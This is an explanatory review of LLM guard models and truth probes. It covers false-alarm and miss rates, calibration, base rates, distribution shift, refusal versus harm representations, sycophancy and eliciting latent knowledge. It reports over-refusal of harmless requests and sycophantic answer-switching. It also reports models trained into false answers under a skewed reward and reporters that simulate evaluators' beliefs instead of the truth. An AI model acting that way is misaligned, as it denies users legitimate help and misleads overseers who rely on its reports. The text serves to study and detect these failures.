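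These rates depend partly on how Hu asked the question. On three of the benchmarks, Hu also swapped the letters, so that B meant "flag". Llama-3.1-8B's average false-alarm rate on them fell from 88% to 37%, so many of its false alarms probably came from a bias toward answer A. On a benchmark of moral judgments, the swap raised OLMo-2-7B's false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instructions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%.

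More capable models can be sensitive to their instructions too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet model 12 versions of the instructions for judging other models' responses. Depending on the version, Claude judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful.

Safety-Flag can't show whether preference tuning, which developers use to teach models to refuse harmful requests, causes over-flagging. All six general-purpose models had already gone through instruction tuning, and Hu tested no base models for comparison. Tuned models also made both kinds of error, flagging harmless items and missing harmful ones. Another reference model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, comes from the same family as Llama-3.1-8B but was trained to reason before answering, and it flagged only 16.5% of harmless items. That difference could come from its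 training or from the extra reasoning.

### Overconfidence

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's fell from 0.198 to 0.035, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.368 to 0.118. But the scaling doesn't change which items a model flags, so Llama-3.1-8B would still flag 85% of harmless items.

OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors but missed more harmful items than any other model. A model's overall calibration error can also combine very different results for harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items, where flagging is correct, and 0.73 on harmless ones.

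Confidence can still help decide which items a person should check. If human reviewers took the half of the items on which Qwen2.5-32B was least confident, its error rate would fall from 13.6% overall to 4.4% on the rest. For OLMo-2-7B, it would fall only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because the model was confident in many of its mistakes.

Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The stated confidence was better calibrated than the letter probabilities for all six models, but it was worse at separating right decisions from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, however, had found stated confidence less well calibrated than letter probabilities on exam questions.

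### Guard models and general-purpose models

Hu left the moral-judgment benchmark out of the comparison with guard models because content policies don't cover most immoral acts. Half of the items are harmful, so the accuracy in the table can be calculated from the other two rates.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 74% | 0.205 |
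| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 80% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 88% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 73% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 82% | 0.076 |

All four guard models had fewer false alarms and better calibration than the average general-purpose model. Llama-3.1-8B raises the average false-alarm rate a lot, but the other general-purpose models still flagged about 23% of harmless items on average. However, Llama Guard 3 missed about a third of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed half. ShieldGemma's content policy covers only four kinds of harm, so some of its misses are correct decisions under that policy.

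The advantage of guard models is smaller against the best general-purpose model. On the same six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B flagged about 20% of harmless items and missed 9% of harmful ones, for an accuracy of 86%. WildGuard and Aegis may also have performed better because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. Without the overlapping benchmarks, the guard models' average calibration error was 0.13, still lower than the general-purpose models' 0.205.

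Some newer guard models rarely flag harmless prompts that contain alarming wording. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its model flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

### When harmful messages are rare

Half of Safety-Flag's items are harmful, but real traffic usually contains a much smaller share. If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful and Llama Guard 3 had the same error rates as in Hu's test, it would catch about 66 of the 100. It would also flag about 475 of the 9,900 harmless messages (4.8%), so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

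More generally, if h is the share of messages that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

h(1 − m) / (h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f)

| Share of messages that are harmful | Share of Llama Guard 3's flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% |

When 1% of messages are harmful, Llama Guard 3 raises about seven false alarms for every harmful message it catches. Using it at that threshold is worthwhile only if missing a harmful message is more than about seven times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Half of its flags would be right only if its false-alarm rate fell to about 0.7% with no increase in misses. WildGuard was more accurate on the balanced test, but when 1% of messages are harmful, it would wrongly flag about 1,300 harmless messages for every 89 harmful ones it caught, so only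 about one flag in 16 would be right.

A test on real traffic gave a similar result. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several guard models on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts that Polish users had sent to chatbots. Annotators then checked the flagged prompts against each model's own content policy. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 10.8% of the prompts, and only 13.6% of those flags were right.

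The team's own model, Bielik Guard, flagged 2.8% of the prompts, and 78% of those flags were correct. It has only 124 million parameters, but it learned from 6,885 Polish texts that more than 1,500 volunteers had rated. It may have missed more harm than the other models, but Wróbel and colleagues couldn't calculate miss rates because they checked only prompts that at least one model had flagged.

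In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on 6,998 pairs of prompts and responses, 3.6% of them harmful. It caught 45% of the harmful pairs, and 17% of the pairs it flagged were harmful. After finetuning on about 30,000 pairs from the same collection, it caught 88%, and 75% of the pairs it flagged were harmful. Correct flags rose from about 110 to about 220, while wrong flags fell from about 530 to about 70.

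Part of the improvement came from learning the researchers' definition of harm, under which a response was harmful only if it went along with a malicious request. The training and test pairs also came from the same sources and seven chatbots. In practice, a classifier will often be used on text that differs more from its training data.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the examples a model was trained on and those it is used on. One task at PAN 2026, a text-analysis competition, involved a large shift. Systems had to classify a user's request and an AI model's written reasoning about it as safe or unsafe. The training examples were in one language and 8,000 to 12,000 characters long, while the test examples covered more than 15 languages and averaged 424 characters.

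In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, Condrey (2026) finetuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, for this task. The model's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, was 0.834 on validation examples but 0.448 on the test set. Random guessing on a balanced test would score about 0.50.

A related task at the same competition, telling AI-written solutions from human ones, shows how such a collapse can happen. The heading "Final Answer" appeared in 93.6% of the training examples Condrey examined and in none of the test examples. A classifier that relies on this kind of cue scores very well in validation because the validation examples contain it too.

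Condrey did better on the safety task by asking two simpler questions. A Claude model judged whether the request was harmful, and a search for typical phrases in 22 languages checked whether the reasoning contained a refusal. Labeling an example unsafe only if the request was harmful and the reasoning contained no refusal gave a score of 0.64. Additional model judgments raised this to 0.66, and the best team in the competition scored 0.75.

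Distribution shift can make a classifier's thresholds work badly even when its ranking of texts stays mostly intact. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish classifier with a separate score for each of five kinds of harm. They tested an early version on direct requests for harmful help, whereas most of its training texts were statements. The average probability it gave to sexual texts fell from 0.78 in validation to 0.21 in this test, but its AUROC for sexual content was still 0.93, so it usually ranked sexual texts above others. Its average F1 over the five kinds of harm was 0.18 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.60 with thresholds chosen for the new data.

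Choosing new thresholds requires data with both harmful and harmless texts, though. When Górski and colleagues fitted the final model's thresholds to part of the set of harmful requests, which contained no harmless texts, the model flagged every harmless text in a separate test. Thresholds fitted to a mixture of harmful and harmless texts lowered its false-alarm rate to 5.5%, with an average F1 of 0.95.

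Those figures come from data similar to the training set. On four other Polish benchmarks, the same model's F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.67 and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 86%. The highest rate was on posts from a discussion site where moderators tolerate a lot of swearing. The classifier had learned to detect offensive language, but the benchmark's labels depended on whether moderators had removed the post. Bielik Guard flagged only 23% of the posts that moderators had left up.

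A high score on a public test doesn't prove that a classifier will do well on new data. Górski and colleagues found that their training data included 899 of the 900 examples in one Polish benchmark. They excluded the model's result on that benchmark, an F1 of 0.997 for detecting harm.

Developers can sometimes detect a shift before they have new labels, because the distribution of a classifier's scores changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a monitoring system that correctly detected a shift in 694 of 800 tests. Developers can use such a warning to decide when to collect new labels, but they can't tell from it which decisions were wrong.

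### Harmless rewording

Small changes in wording can alter a guard model's decision. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a language model to paraphrase chatbot responses and compared six guard models' scores for the different versions. In one example, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe. It gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%, which would cause a false alarm at the usual threshold. Both sentences are harmless refusals, though their meanings differ because the second implies that the conversation was unsafe.

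Pinneri and Louizos measured how often guard models gave at least one paraphrase of a response a different label from the original. In all six models, this happened for less than 1% of responses confidently labeled safe. It happened for 24% to 83% of responses with uncertain labels and 36% to 75% of those confidently labeled unsafe.

These last figures probably overstate the effect of a single rewording, because it was enough for one of several paraphrases to change the label. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning, so some may have toned down the harmful content. For those, changing the label from "unsafe" to "safe" could be correct.

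The researchers then trained the guard models to give all versions of a response similar scores. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the average share of responses whose label changed fell from 45% to 25%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. When the target was the average score of the paraphrases, the models became more consistent but less accurate, because this target pushed their scores toward "safe".

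The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. With these styles, Llama Guard 3 8B changed fewer of its confident "unsafe" labels after the training, but it changed more of its confident "safe" labels (10.0%, up from 6.5%).

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), however, found that rewording in English generally changed the decisions of guard models for AI agents no more than random variation did.

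### Specialist subjects and other languages

Choi and colleagues compared guard models on their own prompts from finance, medicine and law and on six public sets of general prompts. The table gives F1 scores, which are comparable only within each column.

| Guard model | General prompts | Specialist prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 |
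| ExpGuard, without specialist training data | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 93.3 |

ShieldGemma scored very low on specialist prompts, probably in part because its content policy is narrow. WildGuard did well on these prompts without training for the specialist fields. ExpGuard, the researchers' own model, did even better, but only when its training data included specialist examples. Those examples came from the same process as the test, which gives ExpGuard an advantage.

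Some of the labels are also questionable. Although Choi and colleagues describe the whole test set as labeled by experts, people with professional experience checked only the finance labels. One prompt in their data is a question about how to make a risk-free profit by placing bets with several bookmakers. It is labeled "harmful", although according to the accompanying explanation such betting isn't always illegal. A guard model that didn't flag the prompt would be scored as wrong.

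Reliability also depends on the kind of harm. The larger version of Bielik Guard had an F1 of 0.92 for sexual content and 0.88 for self-harm, but only 0.72 for crime and 0.67 for hate. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the low score for hate to how subjective the labels are. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on 32,460 human-labeled examples in 15 categories and found that a single model has trouble handling all of them, because different harms require different boundaries between safe and unsafe. The paper proposes sending each conversation to a guard model that specializes in the relevant harm.

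English results can be misleading for other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of guard models in African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model can do poorly in another language even if it can process that language well, because its training did not teach it to distinguish safe from unsafe content in that language.

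If so, training in more languages should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 for prompts was 0.89 in English and averaged 0.88 in the Indian languages. These results don't show how well it would work in a language it wasn't trained on. Chatbots' own protections also vary by language, though *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found they were usually only slightly weaker outside English.

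### Why a refusal is not a harm judgment

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal differently, so a model that refuses a harmless request may not have classified it as harmful. They recorded the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at two points in the input: the end of the user's request, and the end of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the model begins its answer.

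At each point, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. The activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were closer to the average for answered harmless requests at the end of the request, but closer to the average for refused harmful requests at the end of the formatting. So the models' activations distinguished these requests from harmful ones even though the models refused both.

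This comparison alone doesn't prove that the two representations affect the output differently. To test that, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction, which is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request. They calculated a refusal direction the same way at the end of the formatting. Adding either direction to a model's activations could make it refuse a harmless request.

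They then gave the model a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A model can therefore become more likely to refuse a request without becoming more likely to judge it harmful.

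The activations at the end of the request also worked as a classifier. On harmless requests that the three models had refused, this classifier was right 79% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% to 84% for Llama Guard 3. On harmful requests that the models had answered, it was right 94% of the time for Llama 2, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. So the models often represented a harmless request correctly even when they refused it, but Llama 3 and Qwen2 often didn't represent the harmful requests they answered as harmful.

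Refusal rates are an uncertain measure of how well a model detects harm. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. The model may have been worse at recognizing harm in Turkish, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway.

A refusal also makes an exchange harmless even if the request was harmful. In the collection that Mishra and colleagues used, 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 8.5% led any of the seven chatbots to give a harmful response. The prompt and response labels agreed on only about half of the pairs. Part of the disagreement arose because some prompt labels marked attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, which aren't always harmful requests.

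A guard model that is good at judging exchanges may therefore be poor at judging prompts alone. When researchers gave the finetuned Llama Guard 3 both the prompt and the response, 75% of its flags were correct, but only 7% were correct when they gave it the prompt alone and had it predict whether the exchange would be harmful.

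## Classifiers trained to tell true from false

Zhao and colleagues found that a model can refuse a harmless request even when its activations distinguish that request from harmful ones. Researchers have looked for a similar gap between what models represent and what they output on matters of fact. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations a model produces while it processes true and false statements. A reliable probe could flag a chatbot's false claims much as a guard model flags harmful messages.

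### How a probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a simple design. They start with 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They run each one through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and record the activations at the final period, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. One layer's activations at that point are a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe gives each number a weight and calculates

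p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w · (h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations, μ is the average of h over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Training adjusts w to minimize cross-entropy on the labels "true" and "false", the same loss used to train a guard model. But the language model's parameters stay fixed, so the probe can use only information already in the activations. The last step is to test the probe on 478 statements kept out of training.

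A quicker way to choose w is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then w is (2, −1), and μ is the midpoint, (2, 1.5). A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) gets a score of 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1.5, or an 82% probability of being true. The boundary between the two labels is the straight line where the score is 0. With 4,096 numbers, the boundary is the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface. Researchers call w a truth direction.

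### Why a probe can work when the answers are false

Training scores a model's output, not its activations. A base model that predicts "Sydney" as Australia's capital in a careless forum post still needs the correct answer to predict the text of an encyclopedia. Preference tuning can also make a false answer more likely without removing the model's information that the answer is false.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, produced this situation deliberately. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model some facts and rules and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. The model received the reward for correctly or incorrectly answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. It received the reward for "underivable" only if it also listed everything that did follow and the list passed a check. Before this training, the model's lists passed 77% of the time on an easier version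 of the task, so if both answers had the same reward, wrongly answering "derivable" would get more reward on average. Under rewards like this, many models came to answer at least 80% of the underivable problems wrongly. On the easier version, a linear probe fitted before the training still identified which conclusions followed. The shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues tuned for user satisfaction showed a similar split between their claims and their estimated beliefs.

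A probe can't supply information that the model lacks, so it can't solve the Is-It-Valid problem for a birthday that never appeared in the training text.

### Evidence for a general truth signal

A probe might learn patterns in the wording instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked for this by training classifiers on the words alone, using data from a 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. On most of the datasets, these classifiers did little better than chance. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish-English translations, the word-based classifier scored 0.49, while probes on two language models scored 0.97. Wording explains some other results better. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the word-based classifier scored 0, and the probes scored only 0.07 and 0.55. A classifier that had learned "true if the first number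 is big" would get the "smaller than" statements wrong.

The information also has to come from the model's training. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random parameters. These probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes trained on the pretrained model.

Bao and colleagues then trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. The statements covered six topics: animals, cities, chemical elements, inventors, translations and general facts.

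| Model | Topics on which the probes generalized to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, even if the probe was barely better than guessing. They also took activations from only one layer of each model, and results depend heavily on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 of 32 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes labeled nearly every negated statement wrongly, with an AUROC of about 0. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would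 do this, because a matching pair makes "is in" true and "is not in" false. The probes generalized to negation only in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 for the 8B model, which is about where this change happens, so they may have underestimated how consistently that model represents truth.

Truth probes can keep working after further training. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction once on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 models derived from it. Its AUROC on 200 new statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. The probe would still be a weak alarm, because at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught a median of only half the cases it was meant to detect.

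Even a probe that generalizes widely may not detect truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is. Such a probe could do very well on the locations of cities, since "Paris is in France" is both true and common in text, but label the Great Wall myth true because many texts repeat it. The study found some evidence against this worry, since the direction that separated falsehoods people once believed from other falsehoods was almost unrelated to the truth direction.

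### Reworded statements

If a model represents a fact robustly, a few typos shouldn't matter. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models from four families. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity, *e* raised to the model's average cross-entropy loss per token.

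Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations separated true from false simple statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 when the statements were in their original form, but the AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The standardized slope, where 0 would mean no decline, was −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.64 when the researchers instead asked the model whether each statement was true, so the problem wasn't limited to probes. With a nonlinear probe, the slope ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. So the more capable models that handle negation better aren't necessarily more robust to other changes.

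Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline can't simply be a failure of the original probes to transfer. They attribute it to the model's representations. Negation caused no decline under this design, which suggests that earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes. Some of the decline on other changes may come from damage to the statements themselves, since a typo in a name can make it unclear which city a statement is about. This explanation fits translation less well, because translation reduced the AUROC sharply without raising perplexity.

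### From one task to another

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred well between similar sets of trivia questions but much less well between most other pairs of tasks.

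The researchers compared the probes' directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was above 0.7 between the probes for two sets of trivia questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. Probes trained on six tasks didn't work well on the seventh, where they accepted 34% of the model's wrong answers on average and only 52% of its correct ones. A more cautious method of setting the threshold reduced the wrong answers accepted to 9%, but it also reduced the correct answers accepted to 24%.

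Predicting whether an answer is correct differs from judging whether a statement is true. A model's activations might indicate that a mathematics problem is long or unfamiliar, which would help predict mistakes without representing any particular answer as false. This could partly explain why the results differ from those of Bao and colleagues, who trained their probes on written statements.

Poulis and colleagues found limits to how well probes generalize even among written statements. They trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and tested it on statements listing five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, close to guessing. A new probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained relevant information, but the first probe's direction missed most of it. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations also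 scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

The prompt also changed the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. An instruction to evaluate the statement also helped some probes generalize. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts without the instruction, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 with it. All four models in the study had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

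### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two labels has to assign one of them to every statement, even when neither fits. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) examined such cases in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, using about 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Roughly a quarter of the statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", were about invented things, so no model could have learned whether they were true. These statements had the label "neither".

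The researchers tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three common kinds of probe, trained only on true and false statements, often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. This happened even with an added procedure that let the probes answer "neither" when the evidence didn't clearly favor one label. A score far from the boundary looks confident even if the statement is unlike anything in the training data.

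Their alternative trains separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither", and examines every token instead of only the last. It classified statements more accurately and transferred better to new topics. The results also suggested that "true" and "false" aren't exact opposites in the activations. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a set of directions spans. For these two it was 1.93, close to the maximum of 2, whereas exact opposites would lie on one line and have an effective rank of 1.

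The "neither" detector may partly respond to strange names, since every example in that class contains them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names may not represent ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge. An obscure but real town would be a harder test, because its name looks like any other town's.

### The truthfulness spectrum

A probe can fail to transfer even when the information is still present. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an example from a game in which models compared numbers. With the rule fixed at "greater", a probe could succeed by detecting which number was larger, without using the rule. When the rule flipped, the old probe's score fell to 0 in some layers, while a new probe trained on the same layers scored 1.

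Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use this kind of reasoning in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* to reconcile the conflicting results. They propose that a model has several truth directions. Some work for nearly every kind of statement, some for a few kinds, and some for only one. A probe trained on a single dataset can pick up a mixture of them, so it may transfer well to one new dataset and fail on another.

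To test this, they built datasets of five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. They also used existing tests in which models lie to achieve a goal, such as hiding insider trading. On Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, probes trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the other four and on most of the existing tests. On sycophantic lies, their AUROC was only about 0.55.

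Probes trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist. They then removed the most general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were accurate on the kind of statement they were trained on but close to chance on the others, as the hypothesis predicts.

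They also argue that ordinary cosine similarity can make probes look more different than they are. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is only 0.1. But if the first activation has a variance of 100 across statements, and the other two vary independently with a variance of 1, the first activation largely determines both probes' scores. Weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it gives a similarity of 100/109, or 0.92. This weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. So the right angles that Azizian and colleagues report don't by themselves rule out a shared signal, although their probes' poor results on new tasks are a problem whichever measure is used.

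The jointly trained probe may also be a combination of narrow detectors, even though it covers many kinds of truth. Azizian and colleagues found that adding together the weights of seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. Ying and colleagues accept that a broadly trained probe may work this way, and warn that new kinds of deception could evade it. In their experiments with a smaller model, changing its activations along a general direction made it slightly worse at favoring correct answers, while changing them along most narrow directions made it better. One would expect this if the general direction were a mixture of narrow ones that the model doesn't use to choose answers.

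### Is a sycophantic answer a lie?

The AUROC of 0.55 depends on what Ying and colleagues counted as sycophantic lying. They asked a model science and mathematics questions and treated its first answers as its beliefs. Then they asked again, adding the user's own answer and a biography saying the user had a relevant doctorate. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labeled the new answer a lie. For comparison, they used cases where the user agreed with the model's first answer.

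The 70B model switched answers on 8.5% of the questions, and it switched less often when it had been more confident. Some of these switches may not be lies, because a professor's opinion is evidence, and an unsure model might come to represent the professor's answer as more likely. If a truth probe then classified the new answer as true, it would be correctly reading the model's current representation.

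*Not One Belief* (2026) makes this explanation more plausible. It fitted a probe to a model's first answer and then applied the same probe after the user replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output moved with whichever answer the model kept. If the same thing happened in the sycophancy test, the labels would explain part of the low AUROC, but not all of it, because a probe trained on sycophantic answers could still distinguish them from the comparison cases.

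### What preference tuning changes

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. The directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth were also less similar after tuning. They suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

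This seems to contradict the finding by Du and colleagues that tuning leaves the truth direction almost unchanged. They trained probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to the instruct version. Over six sets of simple statements, these probes averaged 93.2% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for probes trained on the instruct version itself. The refusal direction transferred much less well. Adding the instruct model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse all 100 harmless test requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8.

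The two findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Du and colleagues compared the direction for plain facts before and after tuning. Ying and colleagues measured how far apart the directions for plain facts and sycophancy were in each model. The factual direction could have stayed where it was while the sycophancy direction moved away from it. Du and colleagues could not have seen this because they didn't test sycophancy.

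The evidence for that move is weaker than the evidence that the factual direction does not move. In the Qwen models, Ying and colleagues found the separation only when they penalized large probe weights more strongly. Even in the base models, an AUROC of 0.74 is too low for a dependable detector. Sycophancy can also increase without any such change, because a reward that favors agreement is enough to make agreeing answers more likely.

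Neither comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning, because the chat models had also been instruction-tuned. Du and colleagues did test a version of Llama with instruction tuning alone, and its factual truth direction was also close to the base model's. Testing a similar model in the sycophancy experiment would show whether the separation begins with instruction tuning or only after preference tuning.

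## Is harm easier to classify than truth?

Truth probes and guard models both learn from labeled examples with a cross-entropy loss, so if guard models are more dependable, the reason is probably the labels or the texts. Harm may be easier to classify because people decide what a content policy forbids, so their labels partly define harm, whereas they can only estimate whether a statement is true. Harmful text also often differs from harmless text in topic and wording, while a false statement may differ from a true one only in a date.

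### Where the labels come from

If a forum's content policy bans instructions for picking locks, a lock-picking guide breaks the policy because the forum's owners made that rule. Annotators may misread the rule or the guide, but the owners can settle the matter by clarifying the rule. The truth of a factual claim, however, doesn't depend on anyone's decision. If all the annotators believe the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and label it "true", all the labels are wrong.

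A model trained on such labels may learn what people believe instead of what is true. Suppose annotators label 1,000 statements and get 950 right, and the other 50 are misconceptions they all share. One model gives each statement's true label a probability of 99%, and another gives 99% to the label annotators would choose.

| Model | Loss on the 950 statements | Loss on the 50 misconceptions | Average loss |
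|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the truth | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.24 |
| Predicts the annotators' beliefs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training therefore favors the second model, although it is wrong about 50 statements and the first is wrong about none.

Random mistakes do less damage. If annotators mislabeled 5% of the statements through inattention, nothing in a statement would predict whether it was mislabeled. A model would then reach the lowest average loss, about 0.20, by giving the true label a probability of 95% every time. That model would be underconfident but right about all 1,000 statements.

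*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labels as imperfect measurements of a true value. It distinguishes errors caused by ambiguous items, by annotators' systematic tendencies and by individual annotators' inconsistency. The paper applies this to natural language inference but notes that the same logic extends to toxicity detection, so harm labels can also differ from the true value.

The difference between classifying harm and classifying truth is therefore one of degree. Annotators can misapply a clear rule, and some rules make harm depend on truth. To enforce a ban on dangerous medical misinformation, for example, annotators must know whether a claimed cure works.

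### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem is harder if a model has information that the people labeling its answers lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault where an AI system guards a diamond. The system chooses its actions by predicting what a camera in the vault will show. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage, the system must represent the tampering somewhere. Its developers want to train an extra part, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

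They can train the reporter only on cases where people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator converts what the system represents into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. If the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator outputs "no" and the human simulator outputs "yes". If people mislabel any training cases predictably, the human simulator has the lower loss, like the model that predicts annotators' beliefs.

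Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example in which a user wants an important insight from a superintelligent model. The model outputs whatever the user is most likely to believe, so it blames all problems on the user's outgroup, and the user is delighted.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two theorems about training in which an evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. They show that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model capable enough to earn the highest possible average reward simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly.

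The other theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from the labels of a human engineer, who gets every training example right but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. A model that predicts correctness and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict earn the same reward in training, so a training method with no bias toward one or the other may produce either.

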